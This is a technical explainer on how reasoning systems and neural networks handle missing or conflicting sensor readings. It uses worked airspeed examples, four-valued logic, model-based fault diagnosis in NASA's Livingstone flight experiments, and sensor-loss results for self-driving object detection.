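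To test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set, the solver deletes every rule containing "not C" for some C in the set, then removes the remaining "not" conditions. The set is an answer set if it is consistent and the simplified rules yield exactly those conclusions. If the sensor has failed, the dangerous rule reduces to the fact "clear", so {clear} is an answer set and the vehicle drives on. In the safer version, nothing yields "working", so the only answer set is empty and the answer to "clear?" is "unknown". The vehicle then needs a rule for what to do when the answer is "unknown". *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* gives such a rule for the railway, under which the driver must not cross unless it is established that no train is approaching.

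The programmer could easily undo this work by writing "working ← not fault_reported". If the fault monitor and the sensor share a power supply, a power failure silences both, and the program again concludes that the path is clear. Even a passed self-test only shows that the sensor can detect the test target, and it might still miss a pane of glass.

Answer set programming also applies rules in only one direction, from conditions to conclusion. The program does not infer an obstacle from "clear ← ¬obstacle" and the fact that the path is not clear, so the engineer has to write a separate rule for that inference.

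*The Logic of Logic Programming* (2023) disputes the usual account of "not" in logic programs. It treats a program as a set of definitions, which makes "not" ordinary negation. For instance, if a program fully defines the members of a list, anything it can't derive as a member isn't one. But a sensor log doesn't define which trains exist, so this reading doesn't justify crossing the railway when the log shows no train.

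### Four truth values

Answer set programming handles contradictions much worse than absent facts. If one rule yields "the airspeed is above 200 knots" and another yields its denial, no consistent set satisfies both, so the program has no answer set. Unlike classical logic, the program doesn't prove every statement from the contradiction, but one faulty sensor can still stop it from answering any question, even an unrelated one about the landing gear.

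Belnap's *How a computer should think* (1977) proposed a logic for a computer that receives conflicting information from several sources. Each statement has one of four values, which depend on the reports the computer has received:

| Report for the statement? | Report against it? | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

To find the value of a compound statement, the computer treats the two columns separately. "A and B" has support if both A and B have support, and has something against it if either of them does. "A or B" has support if either of them does, and has something against it if both do. Negation swaps the columns, so the denial of a "both" statement is also "both". The computer accepts a statement if it has support, that is, if its value is "true" or "both".

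In the proof about the landing gear from the opening section, the value of "the airspeed is 250 knots" is now "both", and the value of "the landing gear is down" is "neither" because no sensor has reported on the gear. The computer accepts "the airspeed is 250 knots or the landing gear is down" because the first half has support, and it accepts "the airspeed is not 250 knots" because that also has support. It does not accept "the landing gear is down", which no report supports. A contradiction stays local because a statement's value depends only on reports about its own parts.

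The drawback is that the logic gives up the last step of that proof, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". Engineers use this step constantly, for example when they know that probe one or probe two is blocked, rule out probe one, and conclude that it must be probe two. Belnap's logic doesn't allow this even when the data contain no conflicts, because its rules have to hold for statements that might be "both". A designer can restore the step for statements that are currently free of conflict, but then has to withdraw the resulting conclusions if a conflict appears. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, objects that the logic has no "if-then" connective and calls it "not very useful". Han (2020), in *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming*, adds an implication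 operator and argues that four values suit the gaps and contradictions in answer set programming better than two.

Information can also be lost when one computer passes these values to another. Suppose three air-data computers each send one of the four values to a flight-control computer. If one sends "true" and another sends "both", the flight-control computer could record "both", but this would hide that one source had no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* argues that the receiving computer needs 16 values, one for each combination of the original four. Forwarding the raw readings would probably be simpler.

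### Repairs and source priority

Another way to tolerate a contradiction is to consider every way of removing it. A repair is a maximal consistent subset of the data, meaning that adding any other item from the data would create a contradiction. If we treat each sensor's reading in the lone-dissenter case as a claim about the airspeed, the repairs are {sensor one, sensor two}, which gives 250, and {sensor three}, which gives 130. These match the two maximal consistent sets of assumptions in de Kleer's system.

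A program can accept whatever follows from each repair on its own. Here it accepts "the airspeed is above 100 knots", as de Kleer's system did. Or it can accept only what follows from the intersection of the repairs, meaning the claims they all contain. The two repairs share no claim about the airspeed, so this program accepts nothing about it. Both programs keep an undisputed report about the landing gear.

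The intersection supports only conclusions that every repair also supports, and its extra caution is sometimes right. The conclusion "above 100 knots" is safe only if at least one sensor is correct. If ice has affected all three sensors and the true speed is 90 knots, every repair gives the wrong answer, while the intersection gives no answer.

Knowing which sources are more reliable can narrow the choice of statements to keep. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024, updating a 1992 paper) describes a method that considers statements in order, starting with the most reliable. It keeps each statement that is consistent with those already kept and skips the rest. If some statements are not ranked relative to each other, the method repeats this process for every order compatible with the known rankings and accepts only the conclusions that follow from every resulting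 set.

With no ranking, the three sensors have six possible orders. Sensor one or two comes first in four of them, giving 250, and sensor three comes first in the other two, giving 130. The program can again conclude only that the speed is above 100. But if it knows that sensor one is more reliable than sensor three, three orders remain, all starting with sensor one or two, so the answer is 250 even if the program doesn't know where sensor two ranks.

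Priorities can also override any majority. If sensor three ranks highest, the program accepts its reading of 130 and ignores the other two sensors, and it would do the same if twenty sensors disagreed. This gives the right answer when the majority is wrong and a correct sensor ranks first, but the wrong answer when the only dissenting sensor is faulty and ranks first. A fixed ranking also becomes unreliable once the best probe has iced over. The next section instead derives preferences from the probabilities of sensor faults.

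### Acting on "both" and "neither"

Consider a controller that asks whether the airspeed is above 200 knots. In answer set programming, the designer can avoid the crash described above by writing the sensor rules as defaults: a high reading supports "yes" unless the program has concluded "no", and a low reading supports "no" unless it has concluded "yes". The results are:

| Case | Answer set programming | Belnap's values |
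| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing reading | One answer set, "yes" | True |
| Lone dissenter | Two answer sets, one "yes" and one "no" | Both |
| All sensors silent | Unknown | Neither |

Both methods can handle the missing reading, but their answers, "yes" and "true", don't show that the system has lost a sensor. The designer should therefore track "sensor three is reporting" as a separate statement. Belnap's values also don't record how many sensors support each side. The value is "both" whether the sensors split two to one or ninety-nine to one.

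"Neither" suggests a dead sensor or a broken connection. The controller can request the reading again, switch to another source, or use a fallback such as the pitch and thrust tables. "Both" suggests a live sensor that is wrong, so the controller should isolate the disputed value and look for the fault. Meanwhile, it can choose actions that are tolerable whichever reading is correct. If the airspeed is 250 knots, extending the flaps might damage them, and if it is 130, reducing thrust might stall the aircraft. Holding pitch and thrust steady for a few seconds avoids both mistakes.

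The right response also depends on how the statement is used. The controller should act on a statement that permits something dangerous, such as "the path is clear", only when its value is exactly "true". A single supporting report may be enough for a warning such as "the aircraft is close to stalling", so the controller should also sound the warning when the value is "both".

### Computational costs

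| Method | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Default logic | Harder in general than NP-complete problems: a search over sets of defaults, with a hard consistency test inside it |
| Answer set programming | NP-complete for basic programs without variables: checking a candidate is fast, but finding one can take exponential time |
| Four values | One pass through a statement to find its value |
| Repairs | The number can double with each independent dispute, so 20 disputes can give over a million |
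| Priorities | One consistency test per item for a complete ranking, but up to 3.6 million orders for ten unranked items |

These are worst cases. If every conflict is between two readings and the program has a list of the conflicts, it can find the intersection of the repairs in one pass by dropping every reading on the list. Checking whether two speeds agree is also far easier than checking whether a large set of logical formulas is consistent.

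Another drawback of answer set programming is that most solvers first replace each variable with every value it could take. A rule that compares three airspeeds in whole knots from 0 to 400 could expand into about 64 million versions. This replacement also rules out continuous quantities. The system that Arias and colleagues use works backwards from the question and can keep a condition such as "above 200" without listing every value that meets it.

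Belnap's logic is fast to compute for the same reason that it is weak. If every statement is a list of simple claims or their denials joined by "or", a set of statements implies another only when that other statement contains one of them. A program can check this very quickly, but it can derive little that it hadn't already stored.

### Too little to act on

These cautious rules may leave the controller with no value to act on, because one faulty sensor can turn an airspeed that two good sensors agree on into "both". Of the opening section's 1,000 faulty sets of readings, 600 had missing readings, 390 had one sensor disagreeing with a correct majority, and 10 had a wrong majority, on which a median vote failed silently. A controller that acts only on "true" or "false" answers the 600 and declines the other 400. This removes all ten silent failures but also loses the 390 correct answers that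 the median vote would have given.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful declining is. When the sensors disagree, the vote is wrong in 10 cases out of 400, or 2.5 per cent, so declining is better only if a wrong answer is more than 40 times as harmful. On the earlier harm scale (100 for a bad airspeed, 1 for stopping on the runway, 20 for a handover in the air), the controller should decline on the runway and accept the vote in the air. This assumes that the 2.5 per cent error rate is right, but the rate could be far higher in icing cloud.

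One reply to the objection is that weaker conclusions, such as "above 100 knots", often still hold. Another is to use priorities or to grade the conflict. *A Reason Maintenance System Dealing with Vague Data* (Fringuelli, Marcugini and colleagues, 1991) describes a system that keeps contradictory sets of assumptions and gives each a degree of consistency, so the problem solver can rank the available conclusions and set its own threshold. But if the designer gets the ranking or the threshold wrong, the controller will again act confidently on a bad airspeed.

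## Using a contradiction to find the faulty part

A controller that sets aside a disputed airspeed still has a faulty sensor, and it must identify that sensor before it can make full use of its instruments again. The contradiction is evidence about which sensor is faulty. In consistency-based diagnosis, a program predicts what the sensors would show if every component were working, then compares this with their actual readings. If the two differ, at least one of the components the prediction relied on must be faulty.

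*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented a program of this kind, the General Diagnostic Engine, which uses de Kleer's assumption labels to track what each prediction depends on. Most earlier programs searched for one broken component that could explain every symptom, but this one allows any number of simultaneous faults. The engineer describes how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect, but doesn't have to list the ways a component can break.

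A conflict, called a nogood in truth maintenance, is a set of components that cannot all be healthy. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain every conflict, so it must contain at least one component from each. A diagnosis is minimal if removing any component would leave some conflict unexplained. Below, braces mark conflicts and square brackets mark diagnoses.

### Three multipliers and two adders

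De Kleer and Williams's main example is a small circuit with five parts:

| Part | Calculation | Predicted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

The two outputs, F and G, should both be 12, but an engineer measures F as 10 and G as 12. Nobody has yet measured X, Y or Z, which are inside the circuit.

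The prediction that F is 12 assumes that M1, M2 and A1 all work correctly. Since F is 10, at least one of them is faulty, and the first conflict is {A1, M1, M2}.

The second conflict is harder to spot, because G has exactly the value it should have:

1. If M1 works, X is 6.
2. F is 10, so if A1 also works, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4.
3. If M3 works, Z is 6.
4. If A2 works as well, G should be 4 + 6 = 10.

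But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. M2 is not in it because Y was calculated backwards from F instead of forwards through M2.

The program then builds the minimal diagnoses one conflict at a time. Before it finds any conflict, the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken. The first conflict replaces this with [A1], [M1] and [M2]. A1 and M1 also belong to the second conflict, so [A1] and [M1] remain. M2 does not, so the program extends [M2] with each member of the second conflict in turn, which gives [A1, M2], [M1, M2], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3]. It drops the first two because A1 or M1 alone already accounts for both conflicts. The minimal diagnoses are then [A1], [M1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3].

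In the two double faults, the second fault hides part of the first fault's effect. For example, if M2 gives 4 instead of 6, F becomes 10, but G is still 12 if A2 adds 2 too many. The correct value of G therefore doesn't prove that A2 is working. A program that considered only single faults would never include A2 in a diagnosis.

Reiter, who devised default logic, independently developed a formal theory of diagnosis at about the same time. De Kleer and Williams note that his definition of a diagnosis is equivalent to their definition of a minimal diagnosis.

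### Choosing the next measurement

Suppose each part fails independently with probability 0.01. After the two measurements, [A1] and [M1] each have a probability of 0.478, and the multiple-fault diagnoses together make up the remaining 4 per cent or so. The most useful next measurement is X, because the two leading diagnoses predict different values for it. X is 6 if A1 is broken, since M1 then works, and 4 if M1 is broken, since Y is then 6 and F is 10. Both diagnoses predict that Y and Z are 6, so measuring either would probably change little.

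De Kleer and Williams turn this into a calculation with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. H is zero if one diagnosis is certain and highest if all are equally likely. The program chooses the measurement that leaves the lowest entropy on average. It can rank measurements with a simple score, 1 + Σ p(v) ln p(v), where p(v) is the probability of measuring the value v. (A further term, usually small, covers diagnoses that predict no value.) A score of 1 means the measurement would reveal nothing. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31. The full calculation, which includes some remote possibilities, gives 0.28 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z, so the program measures X next. It plans only one measurement ahead because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

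X turns out to be 6, and the probability of [A1] rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate reaches a threshold such as 0.9. In their example, however, the broken parts are A2 and M2, so a program that stopped at 0.9 would lead the engineer to replace A1, which is healthy. If the program keeps measuring, Y turns out to be 4, which proves that M2 is broken, and then Z turns out to be 6, which raises the probability of [A2, M2] to 0.970. De Kleer and Williams advise a higher threshold where a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences. But the 0.942 was calculated correctly from the assumption that two independent faults are very rare, and in this case two had occurred.

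### A shared cause

In the lone-dissenter case (250, 250 and 130), the conflicts are the two nogoods from the truth maintenance example, each of which pairs sensor three with one of the others. The minimal diagnoses are [sensor three] and [sensors one and two]. Suppose each sensor fails independently with probability 0.01. Then suppose there is also a shared cause, such as ice, that disables the first two sensors together with probability 0.005. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

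| | Independent faults only | With the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only sensor three is faulty | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098 | 0.995 × 0.0098 = 0.00975 |
| Only sensors one and two are faulty | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001) × 0.99 = 0.00505 |
| Odds that the majority is right | 99 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

When sensor three disagrees with the other two, the odds that it is the faulty one are 99:1 if sensors fail independently. They drop to about 2:1 if a shared cause makes the other two fail together half as often as a single sensor fails, and the majority vote is then wrong about one time in three.

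Better sensors don't solve this problem. If each sensor's own fault rate falls to 0.001 and the chance of icing stays the same, disagreements become rarer, but most of them then come from ice, so the odds reverse to about 5 to 1 that the pair is wrong.

The odds in the table reflect only how often each fault occurs, not how well it explains the readings. De Kleer and Williams assume that a broken component gives random outputs. Two sensors that broke independently would then rarely show the same wrong speed, so their agreement would raise the odds in favour of the majority above 99 to 1. Two probes affected by the same ice could easily show similar wrong speeds, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

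De Kleer and Williams assume that faults are independent, and say that an extension to dependent ones would require "voluminous data". A model of three independent sensors requires three probabilities. A full description of how they fail together requires seven, and for 30 components it requires more than a billion. A designer can avoid specifying most of these by adding the shared cause to the model as if it were a component, although this works only for causes that somebody has thought of. For example, "no ice on probes one and two" becomes another assumption behind the first two readings, and the minimal diagnoses become [sensor three], [ice] and [sensors one and two]. The ice then counts as a single fault with its own probability.

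With odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the majority, the program needs another measurement, preferably one that the ice can't affect. Suppose a comparison with ground speed from satellite navigation supports the correct side 98 times in 100. If it supports the majority, the odds rise to 95 to 1. If it supports sensor three, they become 25 to 1 in favour of that sensor, so the comparison can overturn a wrong majority.

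### Livingstone on Deep Space One

NASA has tried this kind of diagnosis in space, where nobody can open the casing and measure X. Its Livingstone program was part of Remote Agent, the software that controlled the Deep Space One probe for parts of a week in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the design. Each component in Livingstone's model has a list of modes, which for a switch include on, off, stuck on and stuck off. Separate monitors convert sensor readings into coarse categories such as "high" or "low". After each command, Livingstone predicts what the monitors should report. If they report something else, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits, using conflicts to guide the search, as de Kleer and Williams did. The same model and search also find the least demanding commands for a recovery.

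Unlike the General Diagnostic Engine, Livingstone explicitly models the ways components can fail. Most components also have an "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour, so the program can diagnose failures that nobody foresaw.

The engineers modelled sensors as components that can fail. Suppose Livingstone commands a switch to turn on, and the position sensor then reads "off" while a current sensor shows that current is flowing. If the switch were really off, the command would have to have failed and the current sensor would have to be wrong. A fault in the position sensor alone would explain both readings, so it is the more likely diagnosis.

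JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports how the software handled four simulated failures:

| Date | Simulated failure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| 21 May | Electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | Sensor failed | Identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it was sensing |
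| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

For the thruster, Bernard and colleagues explain that the error in the spacecraft's orientation could narrow the fault to a pair of valves but not to one of them. Livingstone could still recommend a change of control mode that would help regardless of which valve had stuck. As with the airspeed, a program can sometimes choose a good action before it has finished the diagnosis.

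Remote Agent met all of its objectives, although a deadlock in another part of the software cut the first run short. Livingstone's objectives were to confirm that commands had worked, demonstrate diagnosis and recovery, and accept updates from the ground. These results show that the method could run on a spacecraft, but they don't give an accuracy rate.

The engineers staged all four failures by feeding false monitor readings to the software, and Livingstone handled them. On 21 May an unplanned problem also occurred. As the ion engine was starting up, other software on the spacecraft lost a critical monitor value before it reached Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* reports that Remote Agent correctly stopped sending start-up commands when it received no confirmation, but the missing value left Livingstone with a false estimate of the engine's state. The error turned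 out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues say that repeating each monitor value at regular intervals could have prevented it, but the team had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

In 2004, NASA uploaded a new version to the Earth Observing-1 satellite. The new version's model covered two imaging instruments and the data recorder, as Hayden, Sweet and colleagues describe in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*. The 17 test scenarios consisted of two without faults and one for each of the model's 15 fault modes.

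In one scenario, an instrument's cover appeared to stay closed. Livingstone 2 produced two explanations: the cover was stuck, or both of the sensors that measured its position had failed. It ranked the first higher because it treats two faults as less likely than one. But if both sensors relied on one loose connector, their failure would be a single event, and Livingstone 2 would still count it as two.

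In another scenario, later evidence settled the diagnosis. After a command to open the cover, a sensor kept reporting "not fully open". Either the sensor had failed or the cover had stuck partway. Later, the software commanded the cover to close, and a second sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so only the sensor fault remained. In a third scenario, involving a power supply, no such evidence arrived, and Livingstone 2 kept reporting both possible diagnoses until the end.

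Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report a final count of 16 successes out of 17 in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. Tests on the ground had led the team to expect trouble with one scenario, in which the software enabled a data gate and then disabled it before the first change could show up in the telemetry. The gate had failed to respond to the first command, but its final state was correct, so Livingstone 2 detected no contradiction and missed the fault.

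The team also left the program running for long periods, at least 143 days in total. No component in its model failed during that time, so it had no real faults to diagnose, but it raised two false alarms. In the first, it received data showing a change in the data recorder but not the downlink commands that had caused it. In the second, an overloaded processor delayed the notice of a command, so the program received evidence of the command's effect first. Both times, Livingstone 2 treated a healthy component as faulty because a message was missing or late. Such false alarms were rare, given that the satellite collected images about 15 times a day, or roughly 2,100 times in total.

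Success on staged failures shows that the program recognises the faults its designers described, but not that these are the faults that will occur. The same team chose the fault modes, wrote the model and created the false telemetry, changing only the values needed to represent each fault. A real electrical fault might disturb several readings at once, or come and go. Staged failures also can't test the program's fault probabilities, because the team decides how often each fault occurs. A few components on Earth Observing-1 had failed before the experiment, but the model didn't include them.

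### Limits of the method

An incomplete model can be fairly harmless. De Kleer and Williams point out that a program that misses a valid prediction finds fewer conflicts and so rules out fewer diagnoses, but it never rules out the correct one. A false model is more dangerous because, in troubleshooting, the program takes the model to be correct and attributes any mismatch to faulty components. If the model assumes light wind and the aircraft flies into a strong headwind, healthy airspeed sensors will contradict the ground speed, and the program will look for a broken part. The designer can prevent this by making "the wind is light" an assumption that the program can reject.

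The 1987 method also assumes that a component's behaviour doesn't change over time, which excludes intermittent faults. A probe that ices over and then thaws breaks this assumption. If the program combines readings from before and after the thaw, it may still report the probe as faulty when it is working again. Livingstone 2 can track several faults over time, which helps, but its satellite tests didn't include anything like a thawing probe.

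Connections between components create further problems. The Deep Space One model included three power buses, the lines that distribute electricity, but gave them no failure mode because the engineers considered such a failure too unlikely and too fatal to include. If a bus had failed, Livingstone would have had to explain the result as several separate faults. The spacecraft's engine and solar panels also had separate steering mechanisms that communicated through one circuit board, so resetting the board to fix the engine's steering would interrupt control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues found that the hardest part of checking their models was unexpected interactions between parts built on different, unstated assumptions. They sometimes left a known problem in the model and banned the situation that would trigger it.

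The last limit is computation, because the number of possible sets of faults doubles with each added component. Storing only the minimal diagnoses helps. De Kleer and Williams report that in practice the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, because one to three faults usually explain the symptoms. In the worst case, however, even the number of minimal diagnoses grows exponentially, because it can double with each separate dispute. On Earth Observing-1's slow processor, Livingstone 2 had to stop its search early, and in one test it reported only one of two equally likely double faults.

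De Kleer and Williams recommend generating diagnoses in order of probability and stopping when the probability falls to, say, a tenth of the best one's. This saves a great deal of work, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. If each sensor fails independently with probability 0.01, a failure of both sensors one and two is 1/99 as probable as a failure of sensor three alone. If ice has blocked the first two probes and the model doesn't include ice, the search stops before it reaches the correct diagnosis, and the program reports only a failure of sensor three.

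## Neural networks with missing or conflicting sensor data

A diagnosis program can identify only the faults its model allows for. A neural network needs no such model, but its behaviour is hardest to predict for failures that were not in its training examples.

### Filling the empty slot

The first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so every input slot needs a number. Many programs mark a missing reading with the special value "not a number". Any sum that includes this value also becomes "not a number", so one missing reading could make the entire output unusable. The designer must either fill the slot or change the calculation to skip it.

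The table shows the output, in knots, of the averaging model from the opening section when sensor three sends no data and the other two are correct.

| Method | True speed 250 | True speed 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill with zero | 167 | 100 |
| Fill with the average speed in training (250) | 250 | 183 |
| Fill with the mean of the other two readings | 250 | 150 |
| Fill with zero and add a missingness flag | 250 | 183 |
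| Masked attention | 250 | 150 |

Zero is a poor substitute for a missing airspeed reading because it is also a real airspeed for a parked aircraft, and the model processes it as one. The training average of 250 knots matches the true airspeed here only because the aircraft happens to be flying at that speed.

Imputation replaces the missing value with an estimate, here the mean of the other two readings. This works at both speeds, but later steps receive three readings that agree when only two sensors are working. Suppose the true speed is 250, sensor three gives no reading, and sensor two drops to 130. Imputation sets sensor three's reading to the mean, 190, and a median vote on 250, 130 and 190 then returns this imputed value. Repeating sensor three's last value avoids this, but it replaces the missing reading with a stale one.

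A missingness flag is an extra input that is 1 when a reading is absent and 0 otherwise. It does little for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. If such a model averages three airspeed readings and a missing one is replaced with zero, it needs to add back a third of the true speed, but the flag always adds the same amount. If training sets that amount to 83 knots, the result is the same as replacing the missing reading with 250 knots, which is correct only when the true speed is about 250. A network with more layers can do better because the flag can change how much the other readings count, but its training data must include examples with the flag set to 1. Otherwise the flag's weights may keep their arbitrary starting values, and the first missing reading in operation would add an arbitrary amount to the calculation.

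Masked attention skips the slot. An attention layer gives each reading a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

Masking sets the missing reading's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. With three readings whose scores are otherwise equal, the other two weights rise from one third to one half. But the program must first identify which reading to mask. If a dead sensor keeps sending zeros and the program doesn't detect the fault, that sensor's reading keeps its weight of one third.

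Modality dropout, a training technique that can be combined with any of these methods, removes whole sensors at random so that the network learns to work without them. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses a dropout probability of 0.15 for a network that detects objects around a car with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of sensor, but trains its network on every scene three times, with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone, rather than removing sensors at random.

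### A different predictor for each pattern of gaps

That approach is practical because two sensors have only three useful combinations. With d inputs, there are 2ᵈ patterns of present and missing values, and the best way to combine the readings can differ for each. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is

f(x, m) = E[V | x, m]

which is the expected true speed V, given the readings x that arrived and the pattern m of gaps.

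Three airspeed sensors can be working or failed in eight combinations. If the sensors are equally accurate and fail independently, sensor one should have a weight of about 1/3 when all three are working, 1/2 when one other is working, and 1 when it is the only one left. This amounts to roughly averaging the available readings. If there are none, the best guess is the average speed in the training data. The weighting is more complicated when failures share a cause. For example, if ice tends to block sensors one and two together, a missing reading from sensor one is a reason to give less weight to sensor two, but not to sensor three.

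With 20 inputs there are over a million patterns of missing inputs, and most will rarely or never occur in training. If modality dropout removes each of ten sensors independently with probability 0.15, a particular pattern with five sensors missing appears about once in 30,000 examples. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues proved in *What's a Good Imputation to Predict with Missing Values?* (2021) that a sufficiently flexible model can make the best possible predictions with almost any way of filling the gaps. Their proof assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a designer has to hope that what the network learned from common patterns carries over to rare ones.

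A network can also learn a pattern well and still give wrong outputs if readings go missing for different reasons in use than in training. Suppose the training data come from icy flights, on which a missing reading from one airspeed sensor usually means that the other two read 40 knots too low. The network learns to add 40 knots whenever one sensor gives no reading. If a loose wire then disconnects one sensor on a clear day, the network outputs 290 knots when the other two correctly read 250.

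The reverse mistake is probably more common, because deleting readings at random is the easiest way to create gaps for training. A network trained this way treats the remaining readings as being as reliable as usual. But when ice disables one probe in service, the others may be icing up too. Statisticians, following Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), distinguish gaps that are unrelated to any of the data from gaps that depend on the recorded values or on the missing value itself. Random modality dropout produces only the first kind, whereas ice, heavy rain and power faults also produce the second.

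### What a network learns about conflict

When the sensors read 250, 250 and 130 knots, the averaging model outputs 210 knots, a speed that no sensor reported. A median would output 250 knots however wrong the third reading was. A trained network can learn to behave more like a median, because its layers can reduce the effect of a reading far from the others, but it learns this only for the kinds of conflict that its training covers.

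Suppose every fault in the training data is a blocked probe that reads too low. The highest reading is then always correct, and the network may learn to return it instead of the median. If it does, it will correctly return 250 when two blocked probes give readings of 130, 130 and 250, whereas a majority vote would return 130. But if a sensor sticks high in service and the readings are 250, 250 and 400, the network will wrongly return 400. Tests would not reveal this problem if all the test faults were also low readings.

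The way training scores errors also matters. As the opening section explained, the readings 130, 130 and 250 can occur at a true speed of 250 or 130. If 250 is correct in 10 per cent of such training examples, a network that minimises the average squared error learns to return

0.1 × 250 + 0.9 × 130 = 142 knots

This is the best compromise on average, but it is always wrong. A network that minimises the average absolute error learns to return 130, which is right nine times in ten. Either way, the output is a single number with no sign that the inputs conflicted. To add such a sign, a designer can have the system estimate how reliable each sensor is, how unusual the input is, or how likely the answer is to be right.

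### Reliability weights, unfamiliar inputs and confidence

The usual way to combine measurements of unequal quality is to weight each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If σ is 5 knots for sensors one and two and 50 knots for sensor three, which disagrees with the other two, sensor three gets a hundredth of the weight of each other sensor, and the combined estimate is 249 knots. In learned reliability weighting, the network estimates these errors from the data.

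Narayanan and colleagues do this separately for each cell of a grid laid over the area around the car. For each cell, their network computes a gate g between 0 and 1 from clues such as the density of laser points, the distance from the car and the agreement between camera views. It then combines the camera information C and the lidar information L:

(g·C/σ_C² + (1 − g)·L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

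If the network estimates a large camera error for a dark corner, it relies more on the lidar there. Training never compares these estimates with the sensors' real errors. It adjusts them only through their effect on the detection results and through a term that pulls σ² towards 1. The network could therefore do well on familiar data with error estimates that are unreliable on other data.

A network may also learn to rate a sensor as unreliable because it disagrees with the others, which amounts to a majority vote. In the wrong-majority case, such a network would attribute the 50-knot error to the only correct sensor and return 131 knots.

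Out-of-distribution detection compares an input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input is too unusual. One method measures how far the network's internal values for the new input lie from those for training examples. The detector must check inputs together, because if one airspeed sensor reads 250 and another reads 130, each reading is ordinary and only the combination is odd. If all three sensors read 235 at a true speed of 250, even the combination is ordinary, and the detector misses the error. It may also raise a false alarm when healthy sensors measure something rare, such as an exceptionally strong wind.

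Some detectors fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on pictures of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had been trained on.

A network's confidence is calibrated if the network is right in 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Engineers can often improve calibration by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data. But calibration describes only an average. A median vote got 990 of the opening section's 1,000 faulty sets of readings right. If it reported 99 per cent confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would also report 99 per cent on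 the ten sets in which the majority was wrong.

If ice then made wrong majorities more common, the 99 per cent figure would no longer be true even on average. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that good calibration on familiar data often did not last as the data shifted. Narayanan and colleagues describe their network's confidence as calibrated, but their evidence for the relevant part of its training is a 0.8-point gain in detection score, which doesn't measure calibration.

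### Losing the cameras or the lidar

Recent experiments on sensor loss mostly concern object detection for self-driving cars. The network receives images from six cameras and laser points from one lidar, and must place a three-dimensional box around each car, pedestrian or other object. The standard benchmark, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the network misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

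The table shows how much of its mAP each network keeps after losing all its cameras or its lidar. The first row comes from Narayanan and colleagues, and the others come from Essl and colleagues.

| Network | mAP with both | Retained without cameras | Retained without lidar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 85% | 67% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 96% | 30% |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 91% | 55% |
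| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 84% | 2% |

The researchers simulated all of these losses by withholding data, and MambaFusion and SB-BEVFusion had already trained on the same kinds of loss. Essl and colleagues built their network from BEVFusion, an ordinary network whose design assumes that both sensors are present. By this measure, BEVFusion degrades gracefully if the cameras fail but collapses if the lidar fails. Training with missing sensors raised the figure for lidar failure from 2 to 30 per cent. When both sensors worked, the NDS fell only from 70.3 to 69.7, and the mAP rose slightly.

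The first row is only roughly comparable with the others, because the networks differ in much more than their training. Narayanan and colleagues claim that their system preserves "essential safety margins" after losing a sensor, but they measured detection, not driving. Their network's mAP without lidar is about 50, but an engineer can't tell from that score how many of the missed objects were pedestrians directly ahead.

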